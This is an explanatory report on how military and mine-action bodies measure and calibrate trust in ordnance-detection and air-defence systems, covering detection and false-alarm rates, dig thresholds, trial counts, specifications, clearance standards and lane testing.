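# How military bodies assess trust in autonomous systems for explosive-ordnance detection and rapid response

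## The tasks, the two kinds of error, and what trust means

Explosive ordnance is the military term for munitions that contain explosives, such as shells, mortar rounds, bombs, grenades, land mines and sea mines. Enemy forces laid some of it, and some is left from an army's own firing practice, because a few munitions in every hundred fail to explode. Armed forces search for it with metal detectors, radar, sonar and cameras, and software now helps distinguish munitions from scrap. Air-defence batteries use software for a similar task, but they may have only seconds to distinguish an incoming missile from a friendly aircraft.

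Before a defence ministry fields one of these systems, it needs evidence of how far its people can rely on the results. Much of the public evidence comes from the least hurried of the tasks, the clearance of former firing ranges in the United States. The Defense Science Board (2003), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, estimated that about 10 million acres on some 1,400 sites may contain unexploded ordnance. Its definition of unexploded ordnance excludes wartime mine clearing and battlefield bomb disposal, though some of the same techniques apply. Range clearance is unusually easy to study because the munitions are the armed forces' own. Testers can bury samples in different soils and run controlled trials for little money, which the board contrasted with the difficulty of testing against an unfriendly country's submarine force.

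### From signal to action

In all these systems, a sensor produces a signal, some feature of the signal counts as a detection, and software or a person classifies the detected object. A decision follows, and then an action.

In a hand-held metal detector, a coil sends a changing magnetic field into the ground. The field drives electric currents through any metal object, and the receiver picks up the response. *Comparison of Hand-held WEMI Target Detection Algorithms* (2019) covers a detector that works at many frequencies and logs its position as the operator sweeps. A detection is a response that stands out from the background of the soil. Classification is the harder judgement about what the object is. A "target of interest" is a munition that somebody must remove or, in a test, an inert substitute. Clutter is anything harmless that sets off the sensor, such as shell fragments, nails and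 scrap. The people in charge decide whether to dig or leave the object alone, depending on how much doubt they will tolerate. If they choose to dig, workers slowly excavate around the object and move inward until they can see part of it.

These sensors are good at detection. *Detection and classification from electromagnetic induction data* (2013) reports that they can find mines and munitions containing only a few grams of metal, but that the commercial sensors of the time were poor at distinguishing those from metallic clutter. The response depends on the object's shape, position and orientation together, in a highly nonlinear way, so one shell can give quite different readings depending on how it lies. For example, in magnetometer data from the army's Yuma Proving Ground, which the Defense Science Board reproduced, the average size estimates for 105 mm and 155 mm shells were well apart,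 but the individual estimates overlapped considerably. Researchers are still working on the problem. *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* (2026) applies a neural network to such data, with funding from a Pentagon research programme.

The oldest clearance method, "mag and flag", has almost no classification step. An operator walks the ground with an $800 magnetometer and plants a flag wherever its tone changes, and a team later digs at every flag. The flag is the only record of the signal. Digital instruments store the signal and its location, so an analyst can classify the object at a desk and an assessor can compare the analyst's answers with what came out of the ground. Without that comparison, trust has little basis except the operator's reputation.

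The other systems follow the same chain with different sensors. A convoy's lead vehicle may push a ground-penetrating radar ahead of its wheels, and when software flags a buried shape, the vehicle has to brake before reaching it. A camera drone photographs a field, an image-recognition model marks objects that resemble surface mines, and an analyst looks at the pictures before sending a disposal team. A mine-hunting vessel scans the seabed with sonar, software picks out mine-like echoes among the rocks, and a diver or small underwater vehicle goes down to identify each one.

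In an air-defence battery, the last steps can merge into one. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for a Georgetown University think tank, describes how the American Patriot missile-defence system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile in Iraq on 2 April 2003. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, that order was enough for it to fire a few seconds later, and the pilot died.

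### Missed munitions and false alarms

An explosive-detection system can miss a real target (a false negative) or raise an alarm over something harmless (a false positive). The usual measure of how well it avoids misses is the probability of detection, the share of real targets it finds under stated conditions. A detector that finds 95 of 100 buried shells has a 95% probability of detection for those shells, in that soil, at those depths.

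False alarms are harder to count, because writers use several measures with similar names. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of area searched. The false-positive fraction is the share of clutter items that the system wrongly flags as targets. The Defense Science Board mostly used the ratio of false alarms to real munitions, which it also called a false-alarm rate. This ratio depends heavily on how many munitions the ground contains. The board's examples included a site in Idaho with one munition in 1,000 acres and a site in Alabama with 1,000 munitions in one acre. A detector that raised fifty false alarms per acre at both sites would have a ratio of 50,000 to one in Idaho and one to twenty in Alabama, even though it performed equally well at both.

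Adjusting a detector's sensitivity reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An operator who makes it more sensitive misses fewer munitions but digs up more scrap. A better sensor or classifier reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it.

According to records from three test areas at Fort Ord, a former army post in California, clearance teams dug 12,040 holes and found two unexploded munitions. About 10,200 of the holes held small metal fragments, some 1,700 held no metal, and about a hundred held other ordnance material. The Defense Science Board fairly remarked that most of these holes were not strictly false alarms, since the detector had reported metal and metal was there. But the people paying for the digging needed to know which metal objects were unexploded munitions.

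The cost of such holes became the main argument for better technology. In 2003 the Defense Science Board made a rough national budget, assuming that two million acres actually held munitions, at one per acre, with a hundred false alarms for each. At $150 per empty hole, 200 million holes came to $30 billion. With a share of overheads added, digging up scrap accounted for $39 billion of a $52 billion total. The 75% figure comes from this model and depends on the assumed ratio of a hundred false alarms per munition. Removing the munitions themselves, at $1,000 each, took $2 billion. The board thought absolute cost estimates at the time were probably not accurate to even one significant digit, and it put more faith in comparisons. With ten false alarms per munition instead of a hundred, and cheaper surveying, the total fell to $16 billion. Savings diminished below ten false alarms per munition,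 because surveying, cutting vegetation and removing real munitions cost money however good the classifier is.

A ratio of a hundred to one also means that just over 99% of the objects dug up are harmless. SERDP-ESTCP, the Pentagon's paired programmes for environmental research and technology demonstration, put the share at "often more than 99%" in one place and "more than 90 percent" in another. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's fact sheet on accrediting clearance contractors, *DoD Advanced Geophysical Classification Accreditation Program* (2016), gives about 95%. Sites differ enormously, with the number of holes per munition in the Defense Science Board's data ranging from about ten to about a thousand, so these figures do not form a trend.

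Needless digging wastes money, and ITRC (2014), a coalition of American state regulators, also lists long closures, evacuations, and damage to vegetation and cultural remains among its effects. But a missed munition can kill whoever later builds on or farms the land. Such deaths are rare in the United States, at one or two civilians per decade by the Defense Science Board's rough count, but a death is a far greater harm than an unnecessary hole that costs $150 to dig. The clearance approach ITRC describes reflects this difference, since teams dig up every object the analyst could not classify as well as the likely munitions.

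Finite budgets limit how far that caution can go, and SERDP-ESTCP reports expected completion dates decades away at many sites. Every empty hole dug on one range delays work on another, where munitions stay in the ground longer. A high false alarm rate therefore puts people at other sites at risk.

In air defence, a missed missile may kill the troops it was aimed at, but a false alarm may kill a friendly crew, so the battery cannot safely treat every doubtful track as hostile. On a road, a false alarm halts the convoy, which is itself dangerous in hostile country. An error rate that is acceptable on a disused range in Idaho could be intolerable in either setting. How low the rates must be, and how many trials it takes to show that they are, is a statistical question that starts from these consequences.

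### Trust and trustworthiness

Everyday speech uses "trust" for both a system's trustworthiness and an operator's attitude toward the system. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves reliance for a stated task under stated conditions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, treats trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Konaev and colleagues make the same distinction, citing a statement in an earlier naval-research report that trust "is not an innate trait of the system".

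Trustworthiness and trust require different evidence. Testers learn whether a classifier is trustworthy by comparing its answers with ground truth, the record of what was actually in the ground. To learn whether operators trust it, they have to question the operators or watch what they do. Improving the classifier does not automatically make operators trust it more. Konaev and colleagues found that American defence research had concentrated on building trust "into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability, and had done less work on the people who use it. They regard such features as necessary but insufficient, which seems right, since even an excellent detector doesn't help if soldiers won't use it.

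A military organisation should want users' reliance on a system to match the system's performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test AI during development, calls trust properly calibrated when this is the case. *The More You Know* (2019), a paper on automated driving, credits the idea to work by Muir in 1987. Reliance here means behaviour, which can differ from attitude. A soldier may distrust a detector and still follow it because orders or lack of time leave no alternative.

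Trust can be miscalibrated in either direction. Over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse, is relying on a system for more than it can do, as when a searcher walks freely over ground that a detector has marked clear, even though the detector often misses small grenades. Under-reliance, or disuse, is rejecting a capability that the system has, as when a team keeps digging up everything a classifier ranked as harmless, long after the classifier has proved itself on that site. The team then pays for the technology and gets none of the savings. Sources use the term "automation bias" differently. Konaev and colleagues use it for over-reliance alone, while the Department of Defense glossary applies it to a consistent misjudgement of a system's dependability in either direction.

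Operators' trust can be well calibrated even when the system is bad. If they know that their detector finds only half the mines and act accordingly, they have perfectly calibrated trust in a bad detector. Researchers must measure how a system performs before they can judge whether trust in it is calibrated, so studies of operators depend on performance trials.

### Reliable for what, and where

A system can be trusted only for a particular task, set of threats and terrain. The Defense Science Board thought well of a helicopter-borne sensor array for quickly surveying which land contains metal, but did not want it as the final instrument for telling munitions from scrap. A magnetometer detects steel but not aluminium. A 500-pound bomb is easier to identify than a 40 mm round, because so many other things in the ground look like the smaller round. A towed array that works well on a flat field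 bounces on rough ground, and the resulting changes in signal strength cause both misses and false alarms. Soil moisture limits ground-penetrating radar.

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that machine-learning systems can perform unpredictably outside the conditions they were trained in, and that a dirty camera lens might be enough of a change to cause this. Retraining can also change how a system behaves. A test result therefore describes one version of a system, against certain objects, in certain places, and extending the result to anything else requires further argument.

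The stated conditions also include the human role. A person may have to confirm each of the system's findings before anything happens, or may supervise the system as it acts on its own and be able to stop it. People may instead set limits in advance, such as on the area, duration and kinds of target, and let the system act within them without further approval.

A classifier with the same error rates can be acceptable in one of these roles and dangerous in another. An analyst who checks every flagged image will catch many false alarms but hardly any misses, because the analyst never sees the images the software didn't flag. A supervisor can prevent a wrong action only if there is time to notice it and act, and the Patriot crew had a few seconds. Limits set in advance contain the damage from an error but don't correct it, so relying on them requires the strongest evidence from testing.

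## Error-rate requirements and the number of trials they need

Testers measure a detector's error rates by counting. Rosen and Sherbondy (2000), in *Performance assessment of mine detection systems*, describe the usual procedure in technology demonstrations of the time. Contractors gave the testing agency a list of places where they suspected a buried mine, and the agency laid the list over the ground truth. An alarm on a mine counted as a detection, and an alarm anywhere else was false. As formulas, the three error measures are:

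Probability of detection = targets found ÷ targets present

False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ area searched

False-positive fraction = clutter items flagged ÷ clutter items present

Suppose two acres of test ground hold 40 munitions and 500 pieces of scrap. A detector flags 38 of the munitions, 60 pieces of scrap and 10 spots with nothing in them. Its probability of detection is 38/40, or 95%. Its false alarm rate is 70 alarms over two acres, or 35 per acre. Its false-positive fraction is 60/500, or 12%. The ten empty spots count toward the false alarm rate but not the false-positive fraction.

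False alarm rates can also be measured per unit of time instead of area. Simonson's two-part 1998 report from Sandia National Laboratories, *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems*, allows either. Alarms per hour make more sense for a sensor that watches one patch of sky, and alarms per square metre for a vehicle on a road. In *Experiment design for measuring the probability of detection in remote sensing*, Torrione, Collins and Morton (2014) note that error rates affect how fast a system can advance. A vehicle searching a strip three metres wide covers 30,000 square metres in ten kilometres. At one false alarm per 1,000 square metres, it would stop 30 times, and if each stop took ten minutes, the stops would delay its convoy by five hours.

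The first part of *Statistical Considerations* defines the probability of detection only for mines that the sensor encounters, so a mine in a strip that the operator forgot to sweep does not count. Losses also build up between the sweep and the dig. If coverage, detection and classification succeed 98%, 97% and 95% of the time, the team removes about 90% of the munitions.

### From a ranked list to an ROC curve

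Most classifiers give each object a score, and an analyst sorts the objects from most to least likely to be a munition. The team digs up every object above a point on this list called the dig threshold. The table shows what happens as the threshold moves down a list of ten objects, one object at a time, when four of the ten turn out to be munitions.

| Objects dug | The last one dug was | Munitions found (of 4) | Clutter dug (of 6) | Probability of detection | False-positive fraction |
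|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | munition | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | munition | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | clutter | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | munition | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% |
| 5 | clutter | 3 | 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | clutter | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 7 | munition | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | clutter | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% |
| 9 | clutter | 4 | 5 | 100% | 83% |
| 10 | clutter | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the probability of detection on the vertical axis against the false-positive fraction on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the team has dug up nothing, and ends at the top right, where it has dug up everything. Each munition moves the line up by a quarter, and each piece of clutter moves it right by a sixth. A perfect classifier would rank all four munitions first, so its line would go straight up and then straight across. A classifier that guessed would stay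 near the diagonal.

Changing the threshold moves the team to a different point on the same curve. With the threshold after the fourth object, the team digs one useless hole and leaves one munition behind. With it after the seventh, the team digs three useless holes but leaves no munitions behind.

Analysts often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen munition ranks above a randomly chosen piece of clutter. Here the munition ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the area is 83%. This number can be misleading for clearance, where the position of the last munition matters most and depends on a single object that is hard to classify. If a better classifier swapped the third and fourth objects, the area would rise to 88%, but a team that wanted every munition would still have to dig seven holes.

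In the demonstrations that Rosen and Sherbondy describe, the contractors supplied lists of alarms without scores. Such a list gives only one point on a ROC curve. Suppose one contractor finds 95% of the mines with a false-positive fraction of 20%, and another finds 90% with a fraction of 10%. The first may have a better sensor, or may have set a threshold that raises more alarms. With scores, a tester can compare both contractors at the same false-positive fraction.

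### Where to put the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Call the cost of a dig D, the cost of a missed munition M, and the chance that an object is a munition p. Leaving the object in the ground costs p × M on average. Digging costs D whatever the object is. The team should therefore dig when p × M is greater than D, or

p > D ÷ M

(Strictly, M should be net of the cost of removing the munition, since the team pays that only if it digs.)

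D is easy to estimate, and the Defense Science Board put it at $150 for an empty hole. M is much harder to estimate. Suppose a death counts as a $10 million loss. If every missed munition killed somebody, the team should dig whenever p exceeded 0.0015%, or about one in 67,000. But most munitions left in the ground never kill anyone. If one in a thousand did, a miss would cost $10,000 on average, and the threshold would rise to 1.5%. The two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and testing the classifier doesn't help determine which assumption is right.

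The rule also needs a value for p, which depends partly on how common munitions are at the site. In the Bayesian approach, the analyst starts with the odds that an object is a munition before seeing its signal, and multiplies them by how many times likelier the signal is from a munition than from clutter. *Detection of Unexploded Ordnance* (Deliç) begins with this approach and then turns to minimax methods, which do not need the starting odds. A minimax rule minimizes the average loss from wrong decisions under the worst-case share of munitions. This helps on a site with poor records, but it leads to some unnecessary digging if the worst case does not apply.

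Air defence needs a different version of the rule, because firing is a mistake only when the track is friendly. If F is the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft and H is the loss from letting a hostile missile through, the battery should fire when the chance that the track is hostile exceeds F ÷ (F + H). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. Range clearance can justify digging at a chance of one in several thousand only because the loss from an unnecessary hole is so small.

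### When munitions are rare

A survey of a former range finds 1,000 metal objects, and ten of them are munitions. The classifier has a probability of detection of 95% and a false-positive fraction of 10%, which sounds good. On average it sorts the objects like this:

| | Munitions | Harmless objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99 | 108.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 891 | 891.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

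Fewer than one in eleven of the flagged objects is a munition, because flagging 10% of the 990 harmless objects produces 99 false alarms, while flagging 95% of the ten munitions finds only nine or ten. Crews would still dig only about 109 holes instead of 1,000. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here, since a classifier that called everything harmless would be right 99% of the time and find no munitions.

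If a classifier has a 95% chance of detecting each munition, and detections are independent, the chance of finding all ten munitions on a site is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The team therefore has a 40% chance of leaving at least one behind. To cut that chance to 5%, the classifier would need a probability of detection of 99.5%, or 99.95% if the site held 100 munitions. A landowner will care more about the chance that a munition remains than about the share found.

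This calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are independent. If all ten munitions were of the same type at the same depth, the classifier might find all of them or none. The chance of leaving any behind would then be only 5%, but if the team left one, it would leave all ten.

The roughly 891 objects that the classifier did not flag contain an average of 0.5 munitions, so each has a 0.056% chance of being one. Digging them all up would cost about $134,000, which is worthwhile under the cost rule only if a missed munition costs more than about $267,000. Using the $10,000 figure for a missed munition, the team would dig up only the flagged objects, while using the $10 million figure, it would dig up all 1,000 and the classifier would save nothing.

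### How many trials support a claim

Testers estimate error rates from a limited number of buried objects, so a perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a detector rarely misses. The textbook *Ground Penetrating Radar* gives the example of a detector that finds ten mines out of ten. A detector that finds only 74% of mines would get the same score about one time in twenty.

The general calculation is short. If a detector finds each target with probability p, and the trials are independent, it finds n targets in a row with probability p to the power n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true figure is at least p needs a run so long that a detector with exactly that figure would manage it no more than 5% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

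n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

rounded up to a whole number. For p = 95% the answer is 59, since 0.95 to the power 59 is 4.8%.

If the tester allows one miss, the test needs more trials, because the chance of passing rises to pⁿ + n × pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p) and n has to grow until this sum falls to 5%.

| Claimed probability of detection | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 36 | 58 |
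| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.6% | 748 | 1,185 |

A detector that misses one target in 59 has found 98.3% of them, but at 95% confidence the tester can claim only that its true detection rate is at least 92.2%. The tester has to choose the number of trials and the permitted misses before the test begins. Extending the test to 93 trials after a miss would give a detector with a true rate of 95% two chances to pass, with no misses in 59 trials or one in 93, and would raise its probability of passing from 5% to 7.5%.

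In a test at 95% confidence, a detector below the claimed standard has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. The chance that a detector which passed meets the standard can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good the detectors entering the test are. If twenty manufacturers each submitted a detector that just fell short, at least one would probably pass by luck.

Tests that allow no misses can also reject good equipment. A detector that finds 98% of targets exceeds a 95% requirement, but it has only a 30% chance of finding 59 in a row. To avoid rejecting such detectors, a buyer has to allow some misses and pay for a longer test.

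False alarm rates take less work to measure than detection rates, because clutter is already in the ground, while testers have to make and bury every target. The detector in the opening example raised 70 false alarms on two acres, or 35 per acre. From that result, the tester can rule out a true rate above about 43 per acre with 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is very low takes more ground. Even with no false alarms, the tester needs about three acres to support a claim of less than one per acre. Simonson's second volume gives methods for choosing the size of the test area.

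Showing that a catastrophic error is rare can take an impractical number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that an automated air defence system misidentifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers would need 29,956 independent encounters without a mistake. No armed force could stage that many with real aircraft, so such a claim has to depend on simulation, engineering analysis or limits on when the system may fire.

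### The American specification for hand-held detectors

The Department of Defense's *Detector, Mine, Metallic, Portable* (MIL-PRF-23359H, 1997) sets several requirements of differing strictness for a simple metal detector that signals the operator through a headset.

*MIL-PRF-23359H* requires a probability of detection above 92% in user tests with soldiers. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take at least 36 independent encounters without a miss. A soldier who crossed ten mines with a detector that barely met the requirement would have a 57% chance of missing at least one.

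The bench test allows no misses. A technician puts the detector in a fixture at least a metre from other metal and moves three small objects past the search head, one at a time: a hollow aluminium tube at 13.5 cm, the striker pin of a PMN-6 mine at 7.5 cm and the steel pin of an M-14 mine at 5 cm. Instruments record the headset signal and compare it with the contractor's description of how a detection would sound. Bench measurements hardly vary from one attempt to the next, so a few trials can establish that the coil and electronics work. Three successes out of three would be very weak evidence about performance in a minefield.

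A further test uses three lanes of sand, loam and magnetite, an iron ore that interferes with metal detectors. The detector must find the PMN-6 pin at 10 cm in sand or loam, but only at 2.5 cm in magnetite. A detector could therefore meet the specification and still miss a pin at 5 cm in iron-rich ground.

Each lane contains twelve targets, three of each of four types, and *MIL-PRF-23359H* calls for 37 passes over the lane. The detector fails if it misses any one type seven or more times in a lane. If that limit applies to all 37 passes combined, the detector passes over each type 111 times and may miss it up to six times, a detection rate of 94.6%. If the 111 trials are independent, six misses would support a claim that the true detection rate is at least about 90%, at 95% confidence.

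But the trials are not independent, because the detector passes over the same three objects 37 times each, and each object stays at the same depth and angle in the same soil. If an object lies in an easy position, the detector will find it on nearly every pass, so the later successes add almost no evidence. With a perfect score, the tester could claim a detection rate of at least 97% if all 111 encounters were independent, but only 37% if every pass over an object merely repeated the first, since that would amount to three trials.

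The truth lies somewhere between, and statisticians have a standard formula for it. With k targets, m passes over each and a correlation r between passes over the same target, the number of independent trials that the test is worth is roughly

k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The 111 encounters are equivalent to about six independent trials if r is 0.5, and about 24 if r is 0.1. When r is 0.5, more passes would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed k ÷ r, which is six.

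Burying a new target costs more than driving or walking over an old one again. Torrione and colleagues derived a formula for the relative value of new targets and repeated passes, so that testers can choose the cheapest design that meets their goal. In the standard theory of clustered samples, the best number of passes per target is the square root of (cost of a new target ÷ cost of a pass) × (1 − r) ÷ r, where r is the correlation between results from passes over the same target. If a new target costs 20 times as much as a pass and r is 0.5, the best number is four or five. By this standard, 37 passes over three objects is a poor way to estimate how a detector will perform on mines in general, and is better suited to checking whether a detector and its operator give consistent results.

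The specification also covers factory production, where the sample consists of detectors instead of mines. Under *MIL-PRF-23359H*, inspectors test detectors drawn at random from each batch and reject the batch if they find a single defect; otherwise they accept it. Because the samples are small, a batch with many faulty detectors can still pass. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 detectors, the inspectors test 32, and a batch in which 9% of the detectors would fail still has about a one-in-twenty chance of being accepted. For a batch of eight they test two, and would have about a one-in-ten chance of accepting it even if five of the eight were faulty.

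### Clearance standards in mine action

For a time, the United Nations also set a percentage standard for the land itself, separate from any specification for detectors. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, discusses this standard of 99.6% for humanitarian mine clearance, which the UN was then redrafting after several writers had criticised it. He found "little intellectual foundation" for a replacement, and asked what quality would be acceptable and how anyone could measure the quality achieved.

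*Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, a report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, argues that mines could remain the leading cause of death in a region cleared to the 99.6% standard. A team that met the standard would leave an average of one mine in a field of 250. The report recommends searching the same ground with several tools in succession, provided that the tools are statistically independent. Two independent tools that each find 95% of mines together find 99.75%, because the second catches 95% of what the first missed. The second tool adds its own cost but reduces the share of mines missed from 5% to 0.25%. Independence is hard to achieve. Two metal detectors, for example, will tend to miss the same mines with little metal in them, for the same reason that a second pass over a target adds little to the first.

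The 99.6% requirement was also hard to measure. Testing a method against it takes at least 748 targets, even if the method finds every one. On a real minefield, nobody knows how many mines there were originally, so nobody can calculate the share removed.

The International Mine Action Standards now define clearance without a percentage. *Land Release* (2009, amended 2019), from the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines clearance as removing or destroying all explosive hazards from a specified area to a specified depth "or other agreed parameters". The last phrase dates from 2018. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from GICHD, a Geneva centre that helps the UN produce the standards, explains that depth alone was not enough for places containing improvised bombs. National rules follow the same pattern. Lebanon's mine action centre (LMAC) requires teams to remove all hazards to a specified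 depth and relies on quality management to give communities confidence in the result.

No search method can guarantee that all explosive ordnance has been found, so the international standard, *Land Release*, adds a test of effort. Each country's mine action authority must define "all reasonable effort", which the standard considers complete when committing more resources would be unreasonable relative to the expected results. This test is similar to the cost rule for digging but gives no numbers. *Technical Note 07.11/03* (March 2021) leaves national standards to specify what teams must do to reach the desired level of confidence. Two countries can therefore follow the international standard and still stop searching at different points.

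That flexibility makes sense because ground and hazards differ so much, but it makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a missed mine. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Mine Action Frameworks* warns that worries about the legal and financial consequences of an accident can create doubt about releasing land. An official who would personally take the blame for a missed mine has reason to keep a team searching long after the cost rule would have ended the search.

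Checking the land after clearance does little to resolve the doubt. Such inspections entered the standards in 2000, and GICHD (2012) reported that they had taken much time and money and found very few missed items. Ekenberg, Fasth and Larsson (2018), in *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining*, found that sampling adds little confidence that an area is free of hazards. For example, if a team clears a field of ten mines with a 99.6% chance of finding each, there is about a 4% chance that a mine remains. If inspectors then search 5% of the field again, perfectly, and find nothing, that chance falls only to 3.8%, because any remaining mine was probably in the other 95%. The prospect of an inspection may make the team more careful, but a clean result is not evidence that it did.

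## Tests in prepared lanes with buried targets

A prepared lane is a strip of ground, typically about a metre wide and 15 to 30 metres long, where testers bury targets and record the type, depth and position of everything they bury. This record lets them calculate the share of mines that a search missed, which they cannot do on a real minefield.

*Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 04-2-090A Testing of Hand-Held Mine Detection Systems* (U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground, 2015) describes the army's method for testing hand-held detectors and replaced a procedure from 1969.

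### Building a lane

Testers first choose the soils for the lanes. They can list the soils of likely war zones, ask independent experts how often troops would encounter each one, and build lanes in the most common, which gives an estimate of everyday performance. Or they can use a few soils, such as sand, loam and clay, that range from the best to the worst conditions for the sensor, to see how far performance can fall.

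The targets are inert, but each must contain realistic substitutes for the main charge, the booster and the metal of the detonator. Ground-penetrating radar responds to the whole body of a mine, so an empty case would give the wrong echo. Besides mines, the procedure suggests homemade devices such as plastic jugs, sand-filled pressure cookers, wooden pressure plates and lengths of lamp cord. For clutter, it suggests nails, bottles, cans and rope. Testers should also dig some holes and leave them empty, to catch operators who have learned to look for disturbed earth.

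Digging loosens the soil and leaves visible traces, so the ground needs time to settle after targets are buried. U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground suggests waiting between a day and a month when testing detectors for combat, where mines may be newly laid. For humanitarian demining equipment, it suggests a month or much longer. Before covering each target, surveyors photograph it and record its position to within two centimetres.

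A full test range includes indoor soil bins, calibration lanes and blind lanes. In the soil bins, a robotic arm can move the detector at a fixed height and speed, so the operator does not affect the measurement. Calibration lanes have marked targets, and developers and trainees can use them as often as they like. Blind lanes contain similar targets in positions unknown to the operators, and access to these lanes is restricted until the formal evaluation.

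The procedure's sample table calls for 30 encounters with each type of target for 90% confidence and 18 for 80%, but it doesn't give the detection rate those confidence levels apply to. If a detector detects the target in all 30 encounters, testers can say with 90% confidence that its detection rate is at least 92.6%. These encounters must share the same depth, soil and operator. A test of ten target types at two depths in three soils would therefore need 1,800 encounters for each operator, and most testers have to drop some of the conditions.

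### Running and scoring a trial

The operator calibrates the detector at the start of the lane and sweeps forward. At each alarm, the operator or an assistant puts a numbered poker chip on the spot. Surveyors then record the position of every chip. Nobody may move the chips until the number on the data sheet, the number on the ground and the number surveyed all agree. Afterwards the staff drag the lane to erase footprints and other marks.

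Scorers count a chip as a detection if it lies on a target or within a set distance of the target's edge, a margin called the halo. A second chip in the same halo counts as neither a detection nor a false alarm. A chip anywhere else is a false alarm, even if it marks planted scrap. The area used to calculate the false alarm rate excludes the targets and their halos.

The width of the halo affects the score. The procedure gives four, six and ten inches as examples. Around a mine 10 cm wide, a ten-inch halo covers about four times the area of a four-inch one, so a misplaced chip is about four times as likely to count as a hit. The main text describes the halo as "pre-determined" but allows testers to adjust it afterwards for a new detector, and an appendix derives it from the distances between alarms and targets once the test is over. Testers may adjust it because nobody knows in advance how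 precisely a new detector locates targets. But an analyst who sets the halo after seeing the results can turn near misses into detections, so such a score deserves less weight.

Operators also become familiar with the lanes, and U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground warns that most will try, intentionally or not, to work out where the targets are. Its remedies include rotating operators, reversing the search direction and removing stones that could serve as landmarks. It also recommends testing the army's existing detector on the same lanes. A lane that is too easy raises both detectors' scores, so the difference between the scores is usually more reliable than either score alone.

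Much of what the army learns this way stays secret. Under the procedure's classification rules, testers may not publish a named detector's success rate against a specific model of mine at a specific depth. They may publish the rate if they withhold the detector's name or describe the mine or the depth only in general terms. As a result, public figures are often averages over broad categories, which can obscure a detector's near-total failure to find one type of mine.

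### The standardised sites at Aberdeen and Yuma

*Standardized UXO Technology Demonstration Site Desert Extreme Scoring Record No. 670* (Overbay, Boutin and colleagues, 2005) describes two permanent sites for testing equipment used to clear old firing ranges, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Government staff run the tests and score the results. Aberdeen also hosts the accreditation test for clearance contractors. The buried munitions range from 20 mm projectiles to a 500-pound bomb. Many are "standard" targets, identical in size, weight, filler and residual magnetism, so that variation between munitions doesn't affect the scores.

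The scoring has two stages. The response stage measures whether the sensor picked anything up. On the part of the site called the blind grid, a company reports the signal strength in every square and the noise level below which it would not investigate. In the discrimination stage, the company ranks the squares by how likely each is to contain a munition and states the threshold above which it would dig.

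The ranking can come from software or from an analyst's judgement. For example, NAEVA Geophysics, the company in this scoring record, had a subcontractor fit a mathematical model of an object's response along three axes to each signal. A shell is long and round, so it should have one large response and two smaller, equal ones, while a flat plate should have two large responses and one small one.

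Scoring the stages separately shows whether the sensor failed to detect a munition or the analysis wrongly rejected it. Overbay and colleagues define efficiency as the share of detected munitions that the company keeps after discrimination, and the rejection ratio as the share of false alarms that it discards. Suppose a site holds 100 munitions, and the sensor responds to 90 of them and to 200 harmless objects. If the company keeps 81 munitions and discards 150 harmless objects, its efficiency is 90% and its rejection ratio is 75%, but it has found only 81% of the munitions on the site. Efficiency means little without the response-stage result, because a company whose sensor detected only 50 munitions could score 100% by keeping them all.

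Where the halos of a munition and a piece of scrap overlap, the scoring program assigns alarms to the munition first and ignores any left over. This avoids penalising a company for marking one shell twice, but it can also credit the company with finding a munition when the signal came from the scrap beside it.

### Comparing radars for the Husky

The Husky is a single-seat armoured vehicle that searches roads for mines and homemade bombs with a wide front-mounted radar. When the software raises an alarm, the driver stops and presses a button, and a bar paints the ground over the suspected target for the disposal team. Rosen's *Detecting Improvised Explosive Devices* describes how the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, helped to test the vehicle.

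Competing radars are rarely tested in the lanes at the same time, so soil moisture and target depths differ between trials, and so does the signal-processing software. The institute wrote a program that takes raw data from several radars and applies the processing one step at a time, so that analysts can compare the radars at the same step. In one comparison, three experimental radars passed over a plastic anti-tank mine buried an inch deep. The first, an early version of the Husky's radar, showed the mine as a bright ellipse. The second showed it as one white circle among many others that would have caused false alarms, and in the third radar's image the mine was barely visible.

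A second program, MIDAS, scores alarms against ground truth and draws ROC curves. Rosen shows the curves for two radar systems. At one false alarm per 1,000 square metres, which would stop a convoy 30 times in ten kilometres, one system found nearly all the targets and the other found about 40%. He doesn't say how many targets each curve is based on, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small. The group developing the Husky's algorithms also used MIDAS to check whether each new version was better.

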